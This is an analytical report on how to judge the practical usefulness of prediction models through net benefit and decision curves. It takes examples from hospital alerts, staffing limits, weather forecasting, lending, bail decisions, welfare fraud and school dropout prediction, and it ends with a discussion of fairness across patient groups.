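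Both trials were too small to show an effect on deaths. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies with an overall death rate of 14% and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts. A trial would need about 2,450 patients in each group to reliably detect a drop of that size, from 14% to 11.3%.

One large trial of an early warning system that analyses nurses' notes did find fewer deaths, NEJM Journal Watch reports. Researchers randomised 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. In units with the system, 0.55% of patients died, compared with 0.95% in the others, a difference of one death per 250 admissions.

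The largest of these trials, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026), included about 106,000 Swedish women having breast screening. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and had no more false positives. Net benefit was therefore higher at every threshold, and these figures already include how radiologists responded to the software. Cancers diagnosed between screenings, which are closer to an outcome that matters to patients, were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Interim results also showed a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload, which net benefit doesn't include.

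### Forecast and result side by side

The best test of net benefit would be to publish a model's decision curve, then run a randomised trial of the model and compare the two. No published study seems to have done this, though one could have been missed in so large a literature. *When impact trials are not feasible* presents decision curves as an alternative for researchers who can't run a trial, so researchers may never make the comparison.

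The net benefit would not directly match the trial's result. On the invented ward, the decision curve gives 25 net true positives per 1,000 patients. If doctors already treat 75 of the 100 flagged patients and the alerts lead them to treat the other 25, a trial would find 8 fewer deteriorations per 1,000. To predict the trial's result, researchers would need to know how many flagged patients already receive treatment, how many more would receive it because of the alerts, and how well the treatment works. A trial could collect the first two figures by running the model on the control wards without showing its alerts.

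## What if staff time is limited or the choice is not yes or no?

A decision curve assumes that staff can act on every flag, so the ward with 100 flagged patients can treat all 100. That is realistic for statins, and Stanford's AI institute, HAI, counts heart-risk prediction among the simplest cases partly because statins are widely available. But an intensive care unit or a palliative care team has a fixed number of places, so giving one patient a place means another goes without.

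### How a full schedule raises the threshold

Suppose a team can examine 20 of a hospital's 200 patients each day, and examining a patient is worthwhile at a risk of 10% or more. A well-calibrated model sorts the patients into four groups:

| Risk | Patients | Expected events |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 | 4 |
| 25% | 20 | 5 |
| 12% | 50 | 6 |
| 2.5% | 120 | 3 |

With unlimited time, the team would examine the 80 patients in the top three groups, for a net benefit of 15/200 − 65/200 × 1/9 = 0.039. If it examines only 20 of them, in no particular order, the net benefit is a quarter of that, about 0.010. If it starts with the highest risks, it examines all ten patients at 40% risk and ten of those at 25%, and the net benefit is 0.025.

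A patient with a 12% risk is above the 10% threshold, and examining that patient is worth 0.12 − 0.88/9 = 0.022 true positives. But when staff can't examine everyone above the threshold, that examination could take the place of one for a patient with a 25% risk, which is worth 0.167. The threshold that day is therefore 25%, although a needless examination does no more harm than before. It will change when a nurse is off sick or several very ill patients arrive, so the hospital can't set it in advance by asking doctors about harms.

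### Net benefit under a resource limit

Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, give formulas for the realized net benefit, which is the net benefit a team can achieve with limited resources. A hospital can calculate it before anyone acts on the model's output. In case studies of a hypothetical model for admission to intensive care, they distinguish two kinds of limit. Under an absolute constraint, capacity is fixed, for example at three intensive care beds. Under a relative constraint, staff can add capacity by using extra resources, for example by converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk.

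The ten sepsis patients from the start can illustrate both situations if we assume that patients with sepsis need intensive care and that the threshold for admission is 20%.

| Beds | True positives | False positives | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 4 | 3 | 0.325 |
| Three intensive care beds | 2 | 1 | 0.175 |
| Three intensive care beds, plus converted beds for risks of 50% or more | 3 | 1 | 0.275 |

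Three beds give only 54% of the net benefit that the model has on paper. Converting another bed means cancelling an operation, so the threshold for using one is 50%, where a false positive does as much harm as a true positive does good. The one patient who qualifies has sepsis, so converting a bed recovers 0.10 of the lost 0.15 and brings net benefit to 0.275. If that patient had been healthy, net benefit would have dropped to 0.075. Singh and colleagues likewise found that a relative constraint recovers some of the loss but carries a higher penalty for false positives. The 0.275 is probably too high, because cancelling an operation does harm even when the patient needs the bed.

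### Choosing the top K

When a model fills exactly $K$ places, the share of cases it flags is $K/n$, and Hoessly's formula for net benefit becomes

$$\text{Net benefit}=\frac{K}{n}\cdot\frac{TP/K-t}{1-t}$$

$TP/K$ is the PPV among the $K$ highest-scoring cases, also called precision at K. $K$, $n$ and $t$ are the same for every model, so the model with the highest precision at K also has the highest net benefit, whatever the threshold $t$. People who disagree about harms can therefore still agree on a model, including for public programmes with few places.

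The team still needs the threshold to decide whether to fill every place. If the twentieth patient on the list has a risk of 4% and the threshold is 10%, the team should leave that place empty, and it needs calibrated probabilities to know this.

Acting on everyone is no longer a possible default, so a model has to beat the way staff currently fill the places. Choosing 20 of the 200 patients at random would give a precision of 9%, compared with 32.5% for the model. Experienced nurses would presumably do much better than random, so a hospital would have to measure their precision to know whether the model improves on it.

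### Simulating a working week

Precision at K calculated on a year's pooled records can mislead, because the team can choose only among the patients present each day. Mišić, Rajaram and Gabel (2021), in *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support*, accounted for this in a simulation of 19,331 surgical admissions at a UCLA hospital. In 969 of them (5%), the patient was readmitted through the emergency department within 30 days. Each working day, a simulated clinician saw the eight available patients with the highest predicted risk.

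The study compared two standard scores, HOSPITAL and LACE, with two logistic regression models. The table gives net benefit at a 10% threshold as a number of net true positives. The last column is calculated from the study's counts.

| Model | AUC | Net true positives, no limit | Readmissions among patients seen, Mondays only | Net true positives, Mondays only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOSPITAL | 0.72 | 94 | 86 | 2 |
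| LACE | 0.74 | 96 | 91 | 7 |
| Regression without laboratory results | 0.73 | 102 | 155 | 77 |
| Regression with laboratory results | 0.85 | 350 | 258 | 190 |

The first three models have nearly equal AUC and ordinary net benefit, but the regression model is far better than HOSPITAL and LACE when the clinician works only on Mondays. Those two scores need the length of stay, so they can be calculated only on the day of discharge, and anyone who goes home on a Tuesday never appears on the clinician's list. The regression model can score patients from the end of surgery, which gives the clinician several chances to see them.

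Limited capacity also makes a good ranking more valuable. With a clinician working only on Mondays, the model with laboratory results caught three times as many readmissions as HOSPITAL. With a clinician working Monday to Friday, it caught 1.5 times as many (672 versus 437), because seeing more patients partly makes up for a poor ranking.

The simulated clinician filled every place regardless of risk. Only about 10% of the patients chosen with HOSPITAL on the five-day schedule were readmitted, so at a 10% threshold those visits were barely worthwhile. The simulation is also weak evidence of how many readmissions a hospital would prevent, because Mišić and colleagues assumed, without trial data on the visits, that a visit prevents 10% of them. If the true figure was 5%, using either standard score would lose money on every schedule.

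### Stanford's usefulness assessments

Jung, Kashyap and colleagues (2020), in *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*, simulated a programme at Stanford Hospital that offers seriously ill patients a conversation about the care they would want. The programme makes the offer when a model predicts a high risk of death within 12 months. In a test on 178 patients, the model had an AUC of 0.86, measured against an experienced nurse's judgement.

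They valued each outcome by the patient's healthcare costs over the next six months:

| | Conversation appropriate | Not appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation held | $28,613 | $14,970 |
| No conversation | $37,085 | $11,646 |

The benefit of a needed conversation is $8,472 and the harm of a needless one is $3,324, which implies a threshold of 28%. These dollar values omit what the conversation means to the patient, though the method would work with other units.

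The simulation covered 5,000 days, with an average of 9.4 admissions a day. The nurse considered the conversation appropriate for 29% of patients, or about 2.7 a day, so a team with time for one conversation a day could reach little more than a third of these patients even with a perfect model. The simulation also included patients who declined the conversation or went home before it was finished. Limited capacity and early discharge could reduce net benefit significantly. Following up missed patients after discharge was likely to help more than adding staff on the wards, presumably because it reaches patients missed because of either limited capacity or early discharge.

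The simulation probably understates the effect of short staffing. It capped the number of true positives per day but did not count false positives toward the cap. A real team can't tell the two apart beforehand and would spend time on both.

Stanford now assesses every AI system proposed for its hospitals, using software that simulates the benefit a team could achieve with the staff it has. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes the first six assessments, which also covered finances and ethics. The two projects that went ahead were screening for blocked leg arteries, which would affect about 1,400 patients a year, and a medical coding tool, which would affect about 35,000.

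Callahan and colleagues describe how a hospital chose its AI projects. A tool to detect heart attacks in the emergency department did not advance because it would affect only about 150 patients a year. They cite an estimate that putting one model into use costs over $200,000, which is more than $1,300 for each of those patients in the first year. Net benefit per patient leaves out such fixed costs. They do not report whether the simulated benefits of the chosen projects later appeared.

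### Alert fatigue

Staff who receive many alerts, most of them false, begin to ignore them. The formula for net benefit doesn't account for this harm because it gives every false positive the same weight, $t/(1-t)$, whether it is the first of the day or the hundredth.

In the hospital with 200 patients, alerts at a 20% cut-off would flag 30 patients, nine of whom have the event. If staff responded to every alert, the alerts would be worth 9 − 21/9 = 6.7 net true positives. A 10% cut-off would flag 80 patients and be worth 7.8. But if staff respond to 90% of alerts when there are 30 a day and only 60% when there are 80, the 20% cut-off is better, with 6.0 net true positives against 4.7 for the 10% cut-off.

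If staff respond to a share $f(A)$ of $A$ alerts, and those alerts would be worth $V(A)$ net true positives with a full response, one more alert is worth sending only if the patient's risk exceeds

$$t+(1-t)\cdot\frac{|f'(A)|}{f(A)}\cdot V(A)$$

where $|f'(A)|$ is the drop in the response share caused by one extra alert. If the drop between 30 and 80 alerts is steady, it is 0.006 per alert, and at 30 alerts the formula gives 0.10 + 0.90 × (0.006/0.9) × 6.7 = 0.14. The patients at 12% should not trigger an alert, although each of them is above the 10% threshold.

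Correct alerts add to the load too, as do alerts from other software. Ten systems could each have a positive net benefit when tested alone but do harm together, so a hospital has to look at the total. The response shares above are invented, and a real response may depend on how many alerts are false as well as how many there are overall. A hospital can estimate the relationship from its own alert logs, or it can set a daily limit on alerts, so that the problem becomes choosing the top K.

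### Scoring the same patient every 15 minutes

Epic's sepsis model may score a patient 96 times a day. If errors were independent, a rule with a specificity of 99.9% per score would raise at least one false alarm for 9% of patients without sepsis within a day and 38% within five days. A patient's successive scores are similar, so the real shares would be lower, but they would still grow with the length of stay.

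Repeated scoring also adds a third option, waiting for the next score. Take a patient with a 12% risk of sepsis and a doctor with a 10% threshold. Treating now is worth 0.022 true positives. If a blood result due in an hour will settle the question, waiting is worth 0.12 minus the benefit lost to the delay, so the doctor should wait unless the delay would lose more than 81% of the benefit of treatment. For a patient with a 60% risk, the doctor should wait only if the delay would lose less than about 7% of the benefit. The right threshold for acting now therefore depends on how soon better information will arrive, which an ordinary decision curve doesn't account for.

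The readmission study handled repeated scores by re-ranking patients each working day and removing those the clinician had already seen. A patient who narrowly missed a place on Monday could get one on Wednesday, or might have gone home by then. Each patient therefore counts once, however many scores the model produced. A sepsis alarm could be evaluated similarly, by counting the first alarm that staff act on and treating it as a true positive only if it came early enough to help.

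### Graded responses

A doctor who sees a raised cardiovascular risk can offer lifestyle advice, help with giving up smoking, more frequent check-ups, statins or drugs for blood pressure. Each has its own threshold. Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues (2024), in *The continuous net benefit*, show why adding up the net benefits doesn't work. The unit for statins is one person correctly given statins, and the unit for a lifestyle programme is one person correctly enrolled in it. If the programme prevents half as many events as statins, its net benefit counts half:

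$$\text{Total}=\text{NB}_{\text{statins}}+\tfrac12\,\text{NB}_{\text{lifestyle}}$$

This assumes that the two interventions don't affect each other's benefit. When there are too many possible responses to list, the sum becomes an integral over thresholds:

$$\text{NB}_{\text{cont}}=\int_0^1\omega(t)\left(\frac{TP(t)}{t}-\frac{FP(t)}{1-t}\right)dt,\qquad \omega(t)=\frac{1}{1/B+1/H}$$

$TP(t)$ and $FP(t)$ are shares of the population, and $B$ and $H$ are the benefit and harm of the response whose threshold is $t$. Since $t=H/(B+H)$, the expression inside the integral equals $B\cdot TP-H\cdot FP$. A response gets a large weight only if both its benefit and its harm are large. With a benefit of 10 years of healthy life, for example, the weight is 0.10 if the harm is 0.1 years and 0.91 if it is one year. Like averaged regret, the measure can reproduce the rankings of log loss or the Brier score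 with suitable weights.

They tried the measure on two models built from the Framingham Heart Study. One used only age, sex, smoking and existing cardiovascular disease, while the other had more predictors. After talking to a clinician, they chose weights that rise towards the 10% threshold for statins and are zero above it. The larger model scored 8.2 and the smaller one 7.7, a difference of 0.5 (95% interval 0.3 to 0.8). A score of 1 is equivalent to the benefit of correctly managing one person in every 100 as high risk in every respect.

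The decision curves had already shown which model was better, so the new measure added only the size of the difference. It also depends on weights that nobody measured. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues recommend reporting it alongside decision curves. They advise against using it to pick one model for two clearly separate decisions, since a different model might be best for each.

### Outcomes with more than two categories

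Sometimes the outcome itself has several levels. Quintana, Schmid and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models*, studied patients with acute diarrhoea in Bangladesh, whose dehydration could be absent, moderate or severe. They split the outcome into two yes-or-no questions and drew a decision curve for each:

- For severe dehydration, which requires hospital admission and intravenous fluids, they used thresholds from 5% to 15%.
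- For any dehydration, where missing a case does less harm, they used thresholds from 60% to 80%.

To get a single figure for each model, they divided each net benefit by its maximum, which is the prevalence, and averaged over the thresholds. They then combined the two results, giving severe dehydration about two thirds of the weight. The model for children under five achieved 38% to 52% of the maximum, depending on how they distributed the thresholds, and the model for older patients achieved 47% to 64%. Both models beat the World Health Organization's standard rules whatever weight severe dehydration received.

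Dividing by prevalence changes what the weights mean. Suppose 10% of patients have severe dehydration and 50% have some degree of it. With weights of two thirds and one third, each severe case correctly found counts twice as much as each case of any dehydration before the division, and ten times as much after it. Averaging net benefit over thresholds also raises the problem of units that Flores and colleagues described, which is more serious at thresholds between 60% and 80% than at low ones.

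Asking two separate questions can also lead to contradictory advice. Take a patient with a 12% chance of severe dehydration, a 38% chance of moderate dehydration and a 50% chance of none. With thresholds of 10% for severe dehydration and 70% for any dehydration, the patient should go to hospital for severe dehydration but should not be treated for dehydration at all. To avoid this, clinicians would have to value each possible treatment at each level of dehydration and choose the treatment with the highest expected value. With three treatments and three levels, they would need nine values instead of two thresholds and a weight.

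## Which assumptions fail outside medicine?

Meteorologists worked out the arithmetic of net benefit long before doctors did. In 1919 and 1922, the Swedish meteorologist Anders Ångström published two papers on forecasting that remained largely unknown for decades. Liljas and Murphy (1994), in *Anders Ångström and his early papers on probability forecasting*, describe how he characterised each user of a forecast by the cost of taking protection divided by the value at risk without it.

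### The cost-loss model in weather forecasting

Ångström's idea is now known as the cost-loss model. Protection costs $C$ whatever the weather, and going without it costs $L$ if bad weather comes. If the probability of bad weather is $q$, doing nothing costs $qL$ on average, so the user should act when $q$ is greater than $C/L$. This ratio is the threshold probability $t$. Needless protection does harm $C$, needed protection brings a benefit of $L-C$, and setting $C/(L-C)$ equal to $t/(1-t)$ gives $t=C/L$.

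David Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* cites a cost-loss ratio of 0.125 for gritting winter roads. Suppose a council pays £1,000 to grit its roads for a night and loses £8,000 when ice forms on ungritted roads. Ice forms on 20 nights of a 100-night winter. The council grits whenever the forecast probability of ice exceeds 12.5%, which happens on 40 nights, 18 of them icy.

| Policy | Nights gritted | Icy nights missed | Total cost |
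|---|---|---|---|
| Never grit | 0 | 20 | £160,000 |
| Grit every night | 100 | 0 | £100,000 |
| Follow the forecast | 40 | 2 | £56,000 |
| Perfect forecast | 20 | 0 | £20,000 |

Richardson defines a forecast's value as the share of the possible saving, relative to the cheaper default, that it achieves. Here that is (100 − 56)/(100 − 20), or 55%. Net benefit gives the same answer. At a 12.5% threshold it is 0.086 for gritting every night, 0.149 for the forecast and 0.200 for a perfect forecast, so the forecast achieves 55% of the possible gain over gritting every night. *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*, from ECMWF, the European weather centre where Richardson worked, gives users the same rule for when to act. When a forecast has negative value, ECMWF's *Decisions, decisions* advises users to rely on the long-run frequency of the weather instead.

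The dispute over the Brier score also arose early in meteorology, because Allan Murphy showed in 1966 that the score gives equal weight to every cost-loss ratio between 0 and 1. Most real users seem to have low ratios. Richardson lists ratios of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards and 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft. ECMWF's five-day forecasts of heavy rain, which fell on about 2% of occasions, had an AUC of roughly 0.83 but a Brier skill score of only 0.06, where 0 means no better than forecasting the long-run frequency. Almost all of the forecasts' value went to users with low ratios.

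Gritting suits the model because it meets four conditions. The council bears both the cost of the grit and the consequences of ice. It can measure whether the temperature fell below freezing on any night, whether or not it gritted. Grit works, and the weather doesn't change in response to the forecast. Decisions about people usually fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

### Profit in lending

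Lending comes closest to meeting the assumptions. Chi and Birbil illustrate their points-based method with a public data set of 150,000 borrowers, predicting who will be at least 90 days late on a payment within two years. An earlier late payment adds 9 points to a borrower's score, and using the whole credit limit adds 10. Age, property loans and the number of credit lines each change the score by 1 or 2 points. A score of 9 or less means a risk of 2.8%, and a score of 10 to 14 means a risk of 14.0%. A lender with a 10% threshold would therefore flag applicants with 10 or more points for review.

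The threshold follows from the lender's accounts. If a loan earns a profit $G$ when the borrower repays and loses $D$ when the borrower defaults, refusing a good borrower costs $G$ and refusing a bad one saves $D$, so

$$t=\frac{G}{G+D}$$

A lender that earns $600 on a good loan and loses $5,400 on a bad one has a default-risk threshold of 10%. Charging more interest raises the threshold. The table shows the average profit per loan for three of the score bands, assuming that a higher rate doesn't cause more defaults.

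| Score | Predicted risk | Profit if a good loan earns $600 | Profit if a good loan earns $1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or less | 2.8% | $432 | $1,015 |
| 10 to 14 | 14.0% | −$240 | $276 |
| 15 to 17 | 26.8% | −$1,008 | −$569 |

At the higher price the threshold is 18%, and the middle band becomes worth lending to. A lender can move the threshold by changing its price, but a doctor can't change the harm of a biopsy that way, so a decision curve for credit makes sense only at stated prices.

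Net benefit also counts every default equally, whether the loan was for $500 or $50,000. Credit researchers add up money instead of cases. Thomas Verbraken and colleagues adapted one such measure, expected maximum profit, to consumer credit in 2014. It treats the loss from a default as uncertain, because some defaulters eventually repay everything and others repay nothing. It finds the most profitable cut-off for each possible loss and averages the resulting profits. Like a cost curve, it is optimistic because it assumes the lender always uses the best cut-off.

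These sums count only the lender's gains and losses. A refused applicant who would have repaid might lose a home or a business, while the lender loses $600.

### When one person pays and another gains

A patient can weigh the risk of a needless biopsy against the risk of an undetected cancer because both risks are theirs. In bail decisions, the harms fall on different people. A judge who detains defendants with a predicted risk of 25% jails four people, three of them needlessly, to prevent one offence. Detention harms the defendants and benefits someone else who will never know about it, so the 25% threshold expresses a trade-off that none of these people faces.

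American constitutional law allows detention before trial when the government's interest in safety outweighs the individual's interest in liberty. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson read this as requiring detention to prevent more harm than it causes, with the detainee's suffering counted in full because the law forbids punishment before trial. They tried to weigh both harms from one person's point of view by asking survey respondents to imagine themselves as both detainee and victim, and to say how much time in jail would be as bad as a given crime.

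| Crime | Equally bad time in jail, median answer |
|---|---|
| Burglary | 1 day |
| Robbery | 3 days |
| Aggravated assault | 1 month |

The answers varied little with race, gender or social class, and people who had been in jail or had been victims of crime gave similar answers.

Detention harms the detainee even when it prevents a crime, so the cost-loss model applies directly. $C$ is the harm of a month in jail and $L$ is the harm of the offence. A 25% threshold means the offence is four times as bad as the month. For the median respondent, a month in jail is as bad as an aggravated assault, so $C/L$ is 1, and a judge could justify a month's detention only for a defendant who was certain to commit such an assault. In a study of COMPAS, a widely used risk assessment tool, 2.5% of the defendants in the highest risk group were rearrested for a violent offence within a month. A court would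 have to jail 40 of them for a month to prevent one such arrest.

Rearrest undercounts offences, because the police don't solve them all. Even if the true rate were four times as high, a court would still have to jail ten people for each offence prevented. The survey raises a more serious doubt, because its answers are hypothetical and respondents compare a certain spell in jail with a certain crime. In reality, some people are far more likely to be arrested and others far more likely to be victims. Stevenson and Mayson also leave out the cost of jails and the fear crime causes, though they expect such effects on both sides of the comparison. Their result is good evidence that current practice gives harm to detainees less weight than most people would give the same harm to themselves, but weaker evidence for any exact threshold.

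The threshold for investigating welfare fraud also depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose an investigation costs an agency €500 and recovers €5,000 when the family has cheated. The agency's threshold is then a 10% probability of fraud. If a wrong accusation also costs an innocent family €20,000, the harm of a false positive rises to €20,500 against a benefit of €4,500 for a true positive. The threshold rises to 82%, although the model and its predictions are the same. In the Netherlands, an algorithm deployed in 2013 led to wrongful accusations of welfare fraud against about 30,000 parents, some of whom ended up with debts of hundreds of thousands of euros.

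### When the decision hides the outcome

Calculating net benefit requires counting true and false positives, but a lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, and a court never learns whether a jailed defendant would have offended if released. Economists call this the selective labels problem.

A decision curve can be almost meaningless when past decisions determined whose outcomes were recorded. Suppose a lender refused 400 of 1,000 past applicants, so it never learned whether those 400 would have defaulted. A new model flags 300 of the 1,000 as default risks, including 250 the lender had refused. Of the other 50, ten defaulted. At a 10% threshold, the model's net benefit is −0.022 if none of the 250 would have defaulted and 0.256 if all of them would have, and the lender's records alone can't narrow that range.

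The usual shortcut is to test the model only on people who got a loan. Chi and Birbil's data set, for example, consists of people who already had credit, so its 2.8% and 14.0% risks may not hold for applicants lenders turned away. A lender can get the missing information by accepting a random sample of applicants it would normally refuse. At the lower price in the table above, 100 loans in the middle band would lose about $24,000.

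Courts can't easily run that experiment, but Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used differences in strictness between judges in a 2018 study of bail in New York City. Cases there are assigned to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and 18 of those fail to appear in court, while strict judges release 80 and 14 fail to appear. The researchers know whether each of the 90 appeared, so they can have an algorithm pick the ten riskiest for detention and count how many of the remaining 80 failed to appear. If 12 did, the algorithm chose better than the strict judges.

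The comparison also does not require choosing a threshold, because both policies detain 20 people, just as competing models fill the same number of places in a hospital programme.

The method can test detaining more people than the lenient judges did, but not fewer. For their broader estimates, Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released defendants with similar records. On that assumption, releasing defendants in order of predicted risk would cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no more failures to appear. Judges see things that the records omit, such as a defendant's demeanour or family in the courtroom, and if that information is useful, the estimates are too high.

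Other evidence suggests that judges don't use their discretion well. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed a way to measure the accuracy of bail decisions despite the missing outcomes for detained defendants. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

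This problem doesn't arise when everyone's outcome can be observed, whatever the decision. *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* describes a test of OxRec, a tool that estimates the risk of a violent offence within one or two years of leaving prison. All 1,770 people in the study had already left, so the researchers could check the predictions against what everyone did, and a recalibrated version performed well. OxRec's developers have also brought medical standards to criminal justice. According to *Towards a More Evidence-Based Risk Assessment*, they chose the predictors in advance, reported calibration as well as discrimination, and published the full formula. But the tool is meant to direct support to people after release, so its good results can't justify keeping anyone in prison for longer.

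### When the action may not help

Schools have no way to prevent dropout that is as dependable as spreading grit on ice. Wisconsin ran its Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. Each year it used more than 40 facts about each pupil in the middle grades to estimate their probability of finishing high school on time, and labelled their risk of not doing so as low, moderate or high. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system on about 215,000 pupils.

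The predictions ranked pupils well, with an AUC of 0.80. About 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk pupils and fewer than 70% of high-risk pupils. About 11% of pupils received the high-risk label. By these figures, acting on the label has a higher net benefit than intervening for every pupil or for none at any threshold between roughly 4% and 30%. At a 10% threshold, its net benefit is about 0.024, which is good by the standards of the hospital alarms.

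Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the label helped anyone by comparing pupils just above and just below the cut-offs between risk categories, the design also used in the four-ward study of the Deterioration Index.

| Change of label | Effect on graduation, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate | +2.2 | −2.7 to 7.1 |
| Moderate to high | +4.8 | −2.0 to 11.6 |

If the second effect held for every high-risk pupil, the label would produce about five more graduates per 1,000 pupils, but the interval runs from two fewer to 13 more. A 5-point effect would be large, about the difference between schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles for graduation, so the study doesn't show that the system is useless either.

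The state's education department recommended that schools attend to high-risk pupils first. But according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), it never prescribed how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response. Without that record, nobody can set a threshold for the system, because the threshold depends on how much the schools' help achieves, and help that achieves nothing isn't justified at any level of risk.

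Randomised trials of similar systems have been discouraging. In one trial of 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils, chronic absence fell slightly after a year, but suspensions and low grades did not change. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. Both were too short to measure graduation.

Perdomo and colleagues argue that Wisconsin did not need individual predictions at all. Five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts, and adding test scores, absences and disciplinary records to a model that already uses a pupil's school and district improves it only slightly. If the available help works equally well for any pupil who isn't already very likely to graduate, directing it to the schools with the lowest graduation rates would produce at least as many extra graduates as targeting pupils individually. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this approach would also be more actionable.

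The argument depends on that assumption about who benefits. If tutoring helps a particular kind of pupil most, individual predictions could be useful. Perdomo and colleagues also warn against applying the result to places such as New York City, where schools and neighbourhoods may differ from Wisconsin's. Still, the study shows that a decision curve should compare a model with rules such as "help these five schools", as well as with treating every pupil and treating none.

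### The case against predictive optimisation

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object more broadly to predictive optimisation, their term for systems that use machine learning to predict an individual's future and base decisions about that person on the prediction. They collected 47 examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and closely examined eight influential ones, including COMPAS and the lending platform Upstart. They identify seven flaws that better engineering can't easily fix, and conclude that any such system should be considered illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids them.

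The table lists the flaws with their examples. This report adds the last column, on whether a decision curve drawn from local data would reveal each flaw.

| Flaw | Example | Would a local decision curve reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The decision doesn't help | Setting a higher bail can make reoffending more likely | No |
| The model predicts a stand-in | ImpactPro predicted healthcare costs in place of healthcare needs | No, because the curve treats the stand-in as the event |
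| The data come from elsewhere | Violent reoffending was over ten times rarer in some courts than in the data behind their risk tool | Yes |
| The outcome is hard to predict | Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63 | Yes |
| Performance differs between groups | Oregon withdrew a child welfare tool after criticism of a similar one | Only if each group has its own curve |
| People can't contest the decision | The Dutch welfare algorithm | No |
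| People game the prediction | A proposed score for allocating kidneys | Only after they have started |

A local test can catch the third flaw. If the odds of violent reoffending are a tenth of those in the original data, a defendant with a predicted risk of 20% has a real risk of about 2.4%. A court with a 20% threshold would detain many people whose real risk is below it, and the decision curve would fall below zero.

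Wang and colleagues overstate their claim that nobody can predict social outcomes accurately, with or without machine learning. Wisconsin's system sorted pupils into groups with very different graduation rates. Its problem was what happened after the predictions, which is the first flaw in the table. Wang and colleagues chose the eight systems for their impact, so we can't tell from them how common the flaws are among the other 39.

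Who should bear the burden of proof is more debatable. In a 2024 journal version, Wang and colleagues argue that predictive optimisation fails "on its own terms" because it doesn't deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its developers promise. But a court that drops an algorithm still has to decide whom to release, and judges' unaided predictions have several of the same flaws and, the New York study suggests, are often worse. Making developers justify a system is reasonable, as long as the system is compared with how people would otherwise make the decision.

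### An average can hide a group's loss

A model can have a positive net benefit overall while it harms men and helps women, as in Hoessly's invented example. One response is to require equal error rates for every group, which computer scientists call equalised odds, but this requirement can conflict with giving each person the right treatment.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model finds only two levels of risk, 50% and 5%, and the treatment threshold is 20%.

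| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People at 50% risk | 20 | 60 |
| People at 5% risk | 80 | 40 |
| Sensitivity | 71% | 94% |
| False positive rate | 12% | 44% |

In both groups, the hospital treats everyone above the model's risk threshold and nobody below it. The model's error rates differ only because more people in group B are at high risk. To equalise the error rates, the hospital would have to withhold treatment from some people in group B with a 50% risk, or treat people in group A who are more likely to be harmed than helped by the treatment.

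Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, tested whether this happens with real patients. They trained models to predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, which guides statin prescribing, and compared results by race, ethnicity, sex and existing illness. Some models were trained normally, while others were trained with a penalty for unequal performance between groups or with a focus on whichever group the model served worst. The fairness methods typically gave no group a higher net benefit than normal training followed by a threshold that suited the model's calibration and the patients' preferences.

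Pfohl and colleagues state that the result holds only if places are not limited and the records measure the event equally well in every group. The second condition often fails outside medicine. Police may be more likely to arrest one group than another for the same conduct, and a model that predicts rearrest can then be perfectly calibrated for every group and still be wrong about offending. ImpactPro had the same fault within medicine, because people with poor access to care have lower costs than their needs would suggest.

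Removing the sensitive attribute from the model is not a safe remedy either. In a diabetes screening example from *Designing equitable algorithms*, leaving out race and ethnicity would deny screening to nearly 14% of Asian patients who could expect to benefit, and would subject about 9% of white patients to screening that did them more harm than good.

Wisconsin's scores show how a model with a good AUC can disadvantage a group. Among pupils whose actual graduation rate was 80%, white pupils had a score of about 0.35 and non-white pupils about 0.6. A lower score means a higher predicted risk, so a school that started with the lowest scores would reach white pupils before equally vulnerable non-white pupils. A check of accuracy by group would not have revealed this, because the scores were more accurate for non-white pupils.

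Ordinary net benefit has another blind spot when researchers compare groups. Treating nobody has a net benefit of 0 in every group, even if the disease is three times as common in one of them. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, put the missing burden back:

$$\text{Subgroup net benefit}=1-\pi+\lambda\cdot\text{NB}$$

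Here $\pi$ is the prevalence in the group, and $\lambda$ is the share of the event's harm that treatment removes. The score is 1 for a group in which nobody has the event and 0 for a group in which everyone has it and nobody is treated.

The measure was tested on a model that refers people at risk of type 2 diabetes to a lifestyle programme, using records of 477,558 people from UK Biobank, a large research database. The threshold was 15%, and $\lambda$ was 0.58, the reduction in diabetes reported for one such programme. The figures are per 10,000 people.

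| Group | No programme | With the model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |

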